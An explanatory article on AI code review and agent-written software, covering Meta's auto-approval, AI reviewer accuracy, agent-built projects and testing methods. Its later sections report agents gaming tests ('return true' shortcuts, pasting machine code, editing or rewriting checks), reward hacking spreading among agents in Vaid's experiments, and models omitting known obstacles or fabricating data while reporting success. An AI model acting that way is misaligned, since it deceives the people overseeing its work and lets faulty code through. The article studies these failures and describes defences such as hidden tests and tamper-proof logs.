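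In May, PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, announced its own version of RADAR. It would apply only to changes that were already easy to review and came from maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files (PyTorch, 2026). *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that by November an AI reviewer was approving maintainers' changes. This saves maintainers from waiting for each other, but the AI reviewer doesn't read submissions from strangers, which have overwhelmed projects such as curl.

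### What people stop learning

Before Vercel introduced its system, people approved over half of the pull requests without a comment. The company concluded that mandatory review had been "theater", which seems too harsh, because a reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and learn something about the code. After review became optional, people still reviewed 43% of low-risk changes, which suggests that they found it useful.

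How much understanding a team loses when nobody reads a change depends on the change. Engineers have less to know after an agent deletes dead code. If the agent reorganises working code, the program behaves as before, but an engineer who knew the old layout may no longer recognise a file. RADAR classifies both kinds of change as safe, and neither reverts nor incidents would show the cognitive debt that builds up from unread reorganisations.

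Adams and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They say a network analysis found the trade-off favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They add that this may shift as RADAR handles more changes. They don't present the analysis, so nobody outside Meta can judge it.

Anthropic has said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). This is probably true of most large programs, including those written entirely by people. It is a bigger problem if nobody on the team understands an important part.

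Unread changes also weaken the evidence that RADAR depends on. A runbook is considered trustworthy partly because people rarely reject its changes, but a low rejection rate is weak evidence once people stop reading them. A company could fix this by having people review a small random sample of approved changes. Even if RADAR approved all 25,000 changes on its busiest day, a 1% sample would be 250 reviews. The sample would show whether the AI reviewer was missing problems, and reviewers would still see some of the routine work.

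### When most changes are large

Triage removes a smaller share of the reading than of the changes, because low-risk changes are often short. The ten engineers can read 15,000 lines a week, but with their agents' help they write 36,000. Suppose that 60% of their changes are low-risk and average 50 lines, while the other 40% average 200. Merging all the low-risk changes unread would remove only 27% of the lines, leaving about 26,000 a week, still far more than the team can read.

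This gets worse if agents take on larger jobs, because RADAR only handles changes of low to medium complexity. Lines per change at Meta have already doubled in a year. Relieving reviewers of routine changes is still worthwhile, but it can't make up for growth in the work they have left.

Meta could relax the thresholds again, but they are relative, so "the safest 50%" always contains half of the ranked changes, however dangerous they are. If Meta keeps updating the ranking as agents take on more ambitious work, the safest half will get riskier even if nobody changes the threshold. The AI reviewer's list of risk signals doesn't shift in this way, so safety would depend more on that reviewer.

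Authors could also split a large change into small ones that each look harmless. Splitting is good practice when each piece makes sense by itself, but RADAR scores changes one at a time, and a series of safe-looking changes can add up to a new design that nobody has considered as a whole. To catch this, someone would have to review the plan before the agent starts, when it is easiest to change.

Another approach is to sort the parts of a change instead of whole changes. Salesforce's *scaling code reviews adapting to a surge in ai generated code* describes a tool that keeps a human reviewer but points them to the design decisions, security-sensitive code and riskiest areas. Salesforce considers "diminished scrutiny" a greater danger than uniformly poor AI-written code. Its tool could help with a 2,000-line change that would never qualify for automatic approval. But the reviewer depends on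 the tool to pick the right parts, and it may miss a fault that arises when two ordinary-looking pieces of code work badly together.

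## AI systems that review AI-written code

People who read only the parts of a change that an AI tool selects are relying on AI to review the rest. Many companies now rely on it for whole reviews. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe in 2026, and 47% said their organisations use coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) also reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 14% had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review.

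For now, AI review mostly supplements human review. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. Osmani describes the same arrangement, in which a bot makes the first pass and a person signs off. But 58% said reviewers understand the intent of AI-written code without understanding every detail, so on those teams the AI may be the only one reading the details.

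### How an AI reviewer works

A typical AI reviewer gathers context, proposes possible faults, re-examines each one, and then ranks and reports those it has not ruled out. Suppose an agent adds free delivery to the online shop for orders over £50. The reviewer reads the diff, the code that uses the changed function, the tests and the task description. It finds that the new code compares £50 with the price before discounts, so an order discounted from £55 to £45 would still ship free.

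So far, this is only a suspected problem. The reviewer can check by searching for code elsewhere that already subtracts the discount, or by writing and running a small test with a £55 order. If the problem still seems real, the reviewer rates its severity and comments on the line of code.

Reported faults need to be checked because a language model can suggest a plausible fault in almost any code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed prompts may lead models to report faults in correct programs. Running a test is more reliable than asking the model again, but somebody has to know what the code should do. For example, if nobody has decided whether a £50 threshold applies before or after discounts, the test only checks the code against the reviewer's guess.

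More context can also make AI reviews worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 real pull requests and measured how many of the issues flagged by human reviewers they found. With only the diff, they found 15–31%. All eight did worse when they also received the surrounding code, even in a carefully organised form, perhaps because the extra text distracted them from the change.

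Those results date from March 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The test also measures agreement with human reviewers, so finding a real fault that they missed doesn't count toward the 15–31%. Many human review comments aren't about faults, so a model could score poorly on this test and still be good at finding bugs.

### What false alarms cost

An AI reviewer's recall is the share of real faults that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. A reviewer that flagged every line would have perfect recall but very low precision.

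The ten engineers who produce 36,000 lines a week with their agents might try an AI reviewer. Suppose those lines contain 40 faults and the reviewer has 60% recall, so it finds 24. If a person needs ten minutes to check each report, the cost depends on precision:

| Precision | Reports | False alarms | Time to check them all | Time per real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 6 | 5 hours | 12.5 minutes |
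| 50% | 48 | 24 | 8 hours | 20 minutes |
| 20% | 120 | 96 | 20 hours | 50 minutes |

At 20% precision, checking the reports would take 40% of the team's 50 weekly review hours. That could still be worthwhile, because in 50 hours the engineers can carefully read only 15,000 lines, which contain about 17 of the 40 faults. Even a reader who never missed anything would spend about three hours per fault. A bigger risk is that people who have just dismissed four false alarms won't look properly at the fifth report, which is real.

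A reviewer's precision also tends to fall as the code gets better. If agents start making half as many mistakes and the reviewer raises as many false alarms as before, its 24 correct reports drop to 12 and its precision drops from 50% to 33%. A team would then have more reason to ignore the reviewer, even though it is no worse at finding mistakes.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the precision and recall of AI reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. On the code, Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work in a fresh session had 47% precision and 37% recall, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 36% and 40%. Both models' true precision may have been higher, because Song counted reports of real but unplanted faults as false alarms. A program matched the reports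 to the planted errors, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

### How often developers take the advice

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects through November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people.

Agents made more than three times as many suggestions as people, though, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. The rates imply that about 5,500 of the adopted suggestions from agents addressed defects, compared with about 330 of those from people. These figures include only suggestions with replacement code, and people may prefer to describe defects in words. Any time developers spent on the roughly 73,000 agent suggestions they didn't adopt also has to be weighed against the benefit of the ones they did.

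Adoption is an imperfect measure of whether a suggestion was right. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit moved the same line closer to the suggested code and the pull request was merged. A developer who agreed that there was a fault but fixed it differently wouldn't count. The researchers looked at 383 unadopted suggestions from agents to which somebody had replied:

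| Why developers didn't adopt the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| It was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% |
| They fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary or already handled | 16.4% |
| They said they had fixed it, but no edit was found | 11.2% |
| They preferred a different approach | 10.2% |

Most of the rest were suggestions that developers put off. If this sample were typical, about 24% of the agents' suggestions would have been wrong, and about 37% would have led to some kind of fix. It may not be typical, because at least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended without a reply.

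Human reviewers are also more selective about what they suggest. They offered replacement code in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for agents, and presumably did so mostly when they were confident in it. A human reviewer may also be able to block the change, which gives the author a reason to comply.

The code's author may accept a harmless but pointless edit just to resolve a comment, so adoption doesn't prove that a suggestion was good. On average, adopted suggestions from agents made the code slightly more complex, while those from people made it slightly simpler.

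In more than 95% of their comments, AI agents suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code they asked what the code was for or why it had changed, and in around 5% they shared knowledge about the project. Such questions can reveal that nobody had a good reason for a decision. If an AI reviewer never asks them, a team can fix every fault it reports and still build up intent debt.

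Almost all the code that agents reviewed in this study came from people's accounts, although some of those people may have used AI to write it. Agents reviewed an agent's pull request in only 928 conversations, and in 872 of those the agent was reviewing its own work.

### When author and reviewer miss the same faults

An agent that reviews its own code may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a fault. A different model could share that misunderstanding if it learned from similar data. The number of faults that get past several reviewers therefore depends on how many each one misses and how often they miss the same ones.

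Suppose an agent's code contains 100 faults and each of two reviewers misses 30% of them. If their misses are independent, both reviewers miss 30% of 30%, or 9 faults. If they miss the same faults, 30 go undetected, and the second review finds nothing that the first didn't.

Reality is probably somewhere in between, partly because some faults are harder for everyone to see. Suppose each reviewer misses 90% of 20 hard faults and 15% of the other 80. Each still misses 18 + 12 = 30 in total, but two reviewers now miss about 18 together:

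| Reviewers | Faults missed if all are equally hard | Faults missed if 20 are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 |

With the hard faults, the third reviewer catches only three more. Monperrus recommends using several reviewers, possibly based on different models, and requiring all of them to agree before a change goes in. This catches more faults but also rejects more good changes. If each of three reviewers independently rejects 10% of good changes, together they reject 27%.

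In Song's experiment, one review by Opus 4.6 caught 56 of 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 caught 64. If the models' misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors, but they both missed 65. The models therefore tended to miss the same errors, though the overlap was far from complete.

The pair still caught 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Opus 4.6. This may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the pair combined different models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could easily be chance. The results also varied a lot between runs, with Opus 4.6 catching 56 errors in one and 29 in another.

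Other research suggests that better models won't necessarily make more varied mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong guesses would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the 60% figure may not apply to code.

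Errors that a model plants on purpose are an easy test of shared blind spots, because the model has already identified them as errors. The worrying mistakes are those the author model doesn't detect. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (March 2026) noted that none of the studies it reviewed had directly measured the failures shared by an AI author and an AI reviewer.

### When a review makes the code worse

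A later experiment, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used mistakes that models made naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of programs and either kept each one or replaced it with a corrected version. The reviewers couldn't run the code, and hidden tests decided which programs were correct.

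| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Failures fixed | Working programs broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 | 98 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 | 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 | 96 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own code, it fixed almost two-thirds of its failures, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes. Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing its own code, and having GPT-5.5 review it made the results worse, because GPT-5.5 broke far more programs than it fixed. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct solution with a new design that failed the tests.

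Some of the improvement in the first row may come from Opus 4.7 solving the problem again instead of reviewing the program. Working alone, it solved 106 problems, two more than the pair, at about half the cost. A team with access to the stronger model might do better to have it write the code.

The experiment probably makes AI review look riskier than it usually is. Most AI reviewers leave comments for the author to accept or reject, so they can't break a program directly. They can also often run tests, which would have exposed many of the bad rewrites. But an agent that automatically applies every correction an AI reviewer proposes works much as these models did. In another LeadDev survey, 36% of respondents said they use several agents to rework code until it meets internal standards, before any person reviews it.

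### What agents leave out of their own reports

Reviewers with too much to read may turn to the agent's summary of its work. The summary helps them find the important parts of a change, but it is weak evidence that the change is correct. An agent that misunderstood the task will describe its wrong solution as correct, and may also leave out things that went wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether the models behaved as intended. But they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to a passage from the safety report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file.

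Suppose the online shop asks an agent to update its delivery prices from a courier's price list, but the file is missing. The agent makes up plausible prices, runs the tests, and reports that it has updated the prices and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, and a reviewer who reads only the report has no reason to look for the file.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when prompted. A company that uses the same models in its own tools may need to write similar instructions itself. OpenAI is investigating the causes of the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it reports obstacles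 more carefully under test, omissions could be more common in ordinary work than OpenAI's results suggest.

Agents can also be wrong about what they are able to do. In one 16-turn conversation studied by Zhong and colleagues, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request, and the agent agreed. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

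A log of the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the test results is better evidence, as long as the surrounding software records it and the agent can't edit it. In the delivery example, the log would show the failed attempt to open the price list. Few people would want to read such a log in full, but an AI reviewer could compare it with the agent's summary and point out what the summary left out.

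### The case for letting AI read everything

SmartBear advises people to stop reviewing after 60 to 90 minutes, but an AI reviewer doesn't get tired or bored. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, AI review added only 12 to 25 cents and about 30 to 75 seconds per program. Reviewing changes to a large system would cost more because the AI has to read more code, but the author wouldn't have to wait days for a colleague to be free.

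Without an AI reviewer, many changes would probably go unread. The ten engineers can carefully read 42% of their code. If they catch 60% of the faults in that part, they catch 25% of all the faults. An AI reviewer that reads all the code and catches only 40% of the faults would still catch more than they do. Together they would catch about 55% if their misses were independent, and somewhat fewer if both miss the same hard faults. But if the engineers stop reading because they trust the AI, the total falls to 40%.

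AI reviewers also improve when a team switches to a better model, without anyone having to learn a new system. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 38% of the planted errors on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model from Google, found 20%. But the models that write the code improve as well, and the mistakes they still make may be the ones that reviewers find hardest to catch. Better models will probably leave fewer faults in the finished code, but review may not catch a larger share of the mistakes that the coding models still make.

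Monperrus, who expects AI to replace human inspection, acknowledges that a human reviewer who is unsure will typically say so, whereas an AI may silently approve the code. He proposes training AI reviewers to abstain when they don't know, and to give confidence ratings that match how often they are right. A team could then send the uncertain cases to people. This wouldn't help with faults the AI doesn't notice, because it would have no reason to report low confidence.

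Responsibility becomes less clear when nobody reads the code. LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable if one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Among respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. The person who requested the change may know what it was supposed to do but be unable to tell whether it works as intended.

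Many companies can't tell how well their AI reviewer works. Kerner reports that only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that get past review and reach users, and 24% said they track no measures of review at all. A team can roughly measure its reviewer's performance by planting known faults in copies of its own code, as Song did, and counting how many the reviewer finds. Faults from the team's past incidents would be a harder, more realistic test, since they have already got past at least one reviewer.

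## Programs written by agents and accepted on tests

Some teams have largely stopped reading the code their agents write, and accept it if it passes automated checks. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the security-software company StrongDM each published an account of a project that worked more or less this way. The people who ran the projects wrote the accounts, which are therefore better evidence of how the work was organised than of how well it turned out.

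### Anthropic's C compiler

The most detailed account is Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler for the programming language C. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than eight working weeks to read it all.

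Each agent ran in a loop, starting a new task as soon as it finished one. Agents chose their own tasks, usually picking the next obvious problem. An agent claimed a problem by saving a small file with its name, and later merged its own work. A few agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

Carlini spent most of the effort on the agents' working environment, including the tests, and warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. At first, the agents could also divide up the work by each taking a different failing test. That stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Whether the kernel starts is a single test, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault and overwrote each other's fixes.

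Carlini solved this by compiling part of the kernel with GCC, an established C compiler he could trust. Suppose the agents' compiler handles 100 of the kernel's files and GCC handles the rest. If the kernel runs, those 100 files were probably compiled correctly. If it crashes, an agent gives 50 of them back to GCC and tries again, repeating this until only a few files could be causing the crash. Each agent could start with different files and so find a different fault.

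The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still isn't a replacement for GCC. It fails on some projects, and the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are switched off. It also calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on a PC, because its own code for that stage was too large to fit. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, and new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

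### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

A compiler has a precise job, and thousands of tests for it already existed. OpenAI tried something less well defined, a new internal product whose engineers weren't allowed to write any code. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that after five months the product had about a million lines, including tools and documentation, and hundreds of users inside the company. Three engineers started the project, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken ten times as long, but doesn't say what the project cost.

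The agents merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The million lines of code averaged about 670 per pull request, so each engineer would have needed nearly eight hours a day to read their share at 300 lines an hour. Human review was optional, and agents did almost all the reviewing. The agent that wrote a change reviewed it, asked other agents for reviews, and revised it until they all approved.

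The engineers described tasks in prompts and worked on whatever was holding the agents back. They enabled an agent to start its own copy of the product, operate it through a browser, read the logs and record video before and after fixing a fault. When they put all their guidance in one large file, it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. A file of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents worked better. Automatic checks enforced the design, for example by rejecting code that depended on a layer of the program it wasn't supposed to use.

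These rules alone didn't keep the code tidy. Agents copied whatever patterns they found in the existing code, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote down its preferences as rules and had agents regularly find and fix violations. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows whether the design of such a program will stay coherent over several years.

The team also accepted changes with few compulsory checks, and often reran a test that failed intermittently instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo explains that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for an internal tool, but an intermittent failure can be a real fault that appears only when two things happen at the same moment. In a payment system, such a fault might charge thousands of customers twice before it was corrected.

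### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM prohibited people from writing or reviewing code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes the company's team of three, which began in July 2025. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, which would be at least $750,000 a year for three engineers working 250 days. McCarthy gives no figures for the size of the code or how often it fails.

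Ordinary tests soon proved too weak, because agents took shortcuts such as "return true". For example, if a test checks that a £60 order qualifies for free delivery, a function that always returns "true" will pass, but it will also wrongly give free delivery on a £5 order. Agents could also rewrite tests stored alongside the code.

StrongDM therefore wrote scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from start to finish, and often kept them where the coding agents couldn't see them. A language model judges each run, and the team looks at the share that would probably satisfy the user, which StrongDM calls "satisfaction". This measure suits products that contain AI, since their output varies and can't be compared with one expected answer. But a high score doesn't rule out a serious problem. If 97% of runs are satisfactory, the other 3% could be scattered small annoyances or every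 attempt to cancel an account.

The agents also built imitations of six outside services that StrongDM's software depends on, including Slack and Google Docs. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them and simulate failures that would be dangerous on the real services. But the imitations can contain the same mistakes as the product, much as an AI reviewer can share the author's blind spots. If an agent misreads how Slack handles deleted messages, and the misreading goes into both the product and the imitation, every scenario will pass even though the product will fail with the real Slack.

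Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work, but no human at StrongDM reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the imitation. This is slightly overstated, because StrongDM says people define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle.

| | Anthropic's compiler | OpenAI's product | StrongDM's factory |
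|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | about 1 million lines | not given |
| Time | 2 weeks | 5 months | since July 2025 |
| People | 1 | 3, later 7 | 3 |
| Cost of AI | just under $20,000 | not given | at least $1,000 per engineer per day (advice) |
| Basis for accepting code | test suites and comparison with GCC | automatic checks and AI reviewers | scenarios judged by AI |

### Five ways to test code nobody has read

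Carlini's use of GCC is a form of differential testing, in which programmers give the same input to a new program and a trusted one and look for differences in the output. They don't need a list of correct answers, because the trusted program supplies them. The method misses faults that both programs share and faults on untested inputs. It also flags a correct answer as a fault when the trusted program gives a wrong one.

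In property-based testing, a computer generates random inputs and checks that a general statement about the program, called a property, is true for each of them. For an online shop, one property is that the price of an order doesn't depend on the sequence in which the customer added the items. The computer can test this on thousands of random orders without anyone working out the correct prices. But the test would miss a mistake such as starting free delivery at £60 instead of £50, because the price still wouldn't depend on the sequence.

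Good properties are also harder to find than they seem. Correct code can violate even a plausible one, such as "adding an item never makes an order cheaper". If delivery costs £5 but is free on orders over £50, a £48 order comes to £53, and adding a £3 item lowers the total to £51. Random inputs can also miss the one value that matters. "Over £50" and "£50 or more" differ only at exactly £50.00, and a thousand random totals between £0 and £100 have less than a 10% chance of including it.

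Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool deliberately breaks the code, perhaps by changing the £50 threshold to £60, and runs the test suite. If every test still passes, none of them was checking the threshold. This is a good way to catch an agent that writes many tests that check very little. It doesn't help when the code and the tests are based on the same misunderstanding, because the tests will catch every deliberate change and still pass code that follows the wrong rule. It also can't reveal a feature that the agent forgot to write, because there is no code for the tool to break.

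An agent can't tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen, so hidden scenarios like StrongDM's guard against shortcuts. They miss any situation that the people or models writing them overlooked. They also become less useful if the agent gets detailed results over many attempts, because those results gradually reveal what the scenarios contain.

In a gradual release, a company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of its customers and automatically restores the old one if errors rise. This tests the software under real conditions, but it exposes those customers to any faults. It works well for a checkout page that crashes, less well for rare faults, and not at all for faults that nobody measures. If a fault affects one order in 5,000 and 1,000 orders go through the new version on the first day, there is an 82% chance that the fault won't appear that day. A version that undercharges everyone might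 look like a success, because sales would go up. Restoring the old version doesn't bring back deleted data or recall emails already sent.

Teams can combine these methods, and each covers some of the others' gaps. All except differential testing require someone to decide what the software should do or which results count as a failure.

### Rebuilding a program that already exists

When agents rebuild an existing program, they can find out nearly everything the new one should do by running the original. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, measures how well models can rebuild programs this way. A model can run the original any number of times and read its documentation, but can't see its source code or use the internet. The new program has to produce exactly the same output as the original.

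The benchmark has 25 programs, each with hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the model, which stops it from just storing the right answers. Epoch AI scores the model's code on a separate system that doesn't have the original program, so the code can't call it. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take a person 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which doesn't count as a solution under the benchmark's rules but would be good enough for most users. A model worked for up to 19 days on the largest projects.

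The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with a score of 56% when the benchmark was released in June, and that no model could complete the most complex programs. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Import AI (2026). The original programs are open source, so models may have memorized some of their code in training. Epoch AI can't rule this out, but models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they had.

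In a much larger project, Maurice Heumann used agents to rebuild the source code of the 2009 video game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from the finished program, first without a reference to compare their work with and then with one. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes the three-month project, which Heumann estimates used 600 to 700 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). That is about 300 times as many as the C compiler project used. Heumann puts the cost at about €1,200 through flat-rate subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 at the prices for individual use.

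For the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. The code was very readable, but the agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. The reviewer let these errors through because it had no objective standard to apply and was persuaded by the coding agents' comments justifying their changes. Trying to fix the code took longer than starting again would have.

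Heumann then found the compiler the game's developers had used and wrote a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original, byte for byte. If the machine code matches and refers to the same data, the function behaves identically, including any bugs. Cheaper models that had produced very bad results now did useful work, because the script showed them exactly when they were wrong. Almost two months later, the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% matched. Heumann believes the other 16% also behave correctly, and reports that the game runs flawlessly.

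Such comparisons are a large part of why hobbyists have adapted dozens of console games for PCs in a few months. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* explains that an agent can keep trying until the result matches, so its mistakes slow the work but don't remain in the finished code.

The original program helps to check a copy only where someone can run both and compare them. When researchers at the security company Intezer had agents rebuild Slack, they could download the app but not its server. The agents built a substitute server from Slack's documentation and the app's network traffic, according to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026). They had to guess any server behaviour that appeared in neither source. Photocraft, an AI-written imitation of Photoshop, closely copies its menus and most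 everyday functions. But users report that it sometimes deletes their images, and it can't open Photoshop's own files, according to Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe*.

### Products with nothing to compare against

An agent working on the game can look up how far a grenade travels in the old program, but a new product has no original to check. Somebody has to decide a new shop's rule on gift cards, for example, and put it into a test. Somebody also has to do this for StrongDM's own product, because the company's imitations show only how other software, such as Slack, should behave.

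Many programming jobs fall between these two cases. A company that translates an old system into a newer language, or makes it faster without changing what it does, can test the new version against the old one. Willison quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler. Lattner thinks that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming a job for AI, and that design matters more as AI takes over the implementation.

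Even a new product gets a partial reference once people use it. A team can record how version one responds to thousands of real requests and check whether version two responds the same way. This catches accidental changes, but it also flags every deliberate change, and somebody has to tell the two apart. The comparison also treats version one's mistakes as correct, so version two passes when it repeats them.

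### Passing the tests without doing the work

Heumann's agents tried to cheat as soon as the byte-for-byte check was in place. Some pasted in the game's machine instructions instead of writing ordinary code. Others repeatedly tried to edit the script to make it skip their function. Heumann banned the pasted instructions and had a separate system verify that the script was unchanged.

Reward hacking of this kind can spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The experiments used programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. For example, a function might be meant to add two numbers, but a test expects 2 and 2 to make 5. An agent can respond honestly by writing a correct function that fails the test, or by stopping to report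 the problem. It can also cheat by adding a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. The instructions explicitly forbade this kind of cheating.

When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put the same model in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents that saw a cheat may have had problems that were easier to cheat on, but Vaid got similar results after planting the cheat in the record.

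One accepted cheat was enough to change most agents' behaviour, though models differed:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions said that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that statement, even though no one had cheated before them. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and instructions without the statement. Accurately telling agents how a team accepts code can therefore be enough to start the cheating.

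Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Anthropic models or other tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals to other agents that cheating is allowed, and that any working cheat, accepted or not, also shows them how to cheat. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid didn't test this.

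Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if the cheat was already recorded as accepted. In an experiment with unlabelled cheats, two warnings reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 2.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. With one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the agents in these networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules.

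These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so agents could pass only by cheating, whereas most real tests can be passed honestly. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single model. The comparisons between conditions are stronger evidence, since Vaid often changed only one line of what the agents saw and planned the analysis in advance.

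The same thing could happen in projects like Carlini's and Lopopolo's, where many agents build on the same code. Lopopolo had already noticed that agents copy bad patterns they find in the code. If a shortcut passes the tests and is merged into the main code, every later agent can see a cheat that was accepted. Starting each task with a fresh agent may limit the damage. In Vaid's experiments, after a cheat was accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 39% of fresh agents given only the earlier agent's notes. Without any earlier cheat, the rate was 32%.

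### What hidden tests can fix

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. A line that returns 5 for 2 + 2 might pass the visible test, but it would fail a correct hidden test of the same sum. More commonly, hidden tests catch code that handles only the examples the agent was shown. Heumann found that agents shouldn't be able to edit either set of tests.

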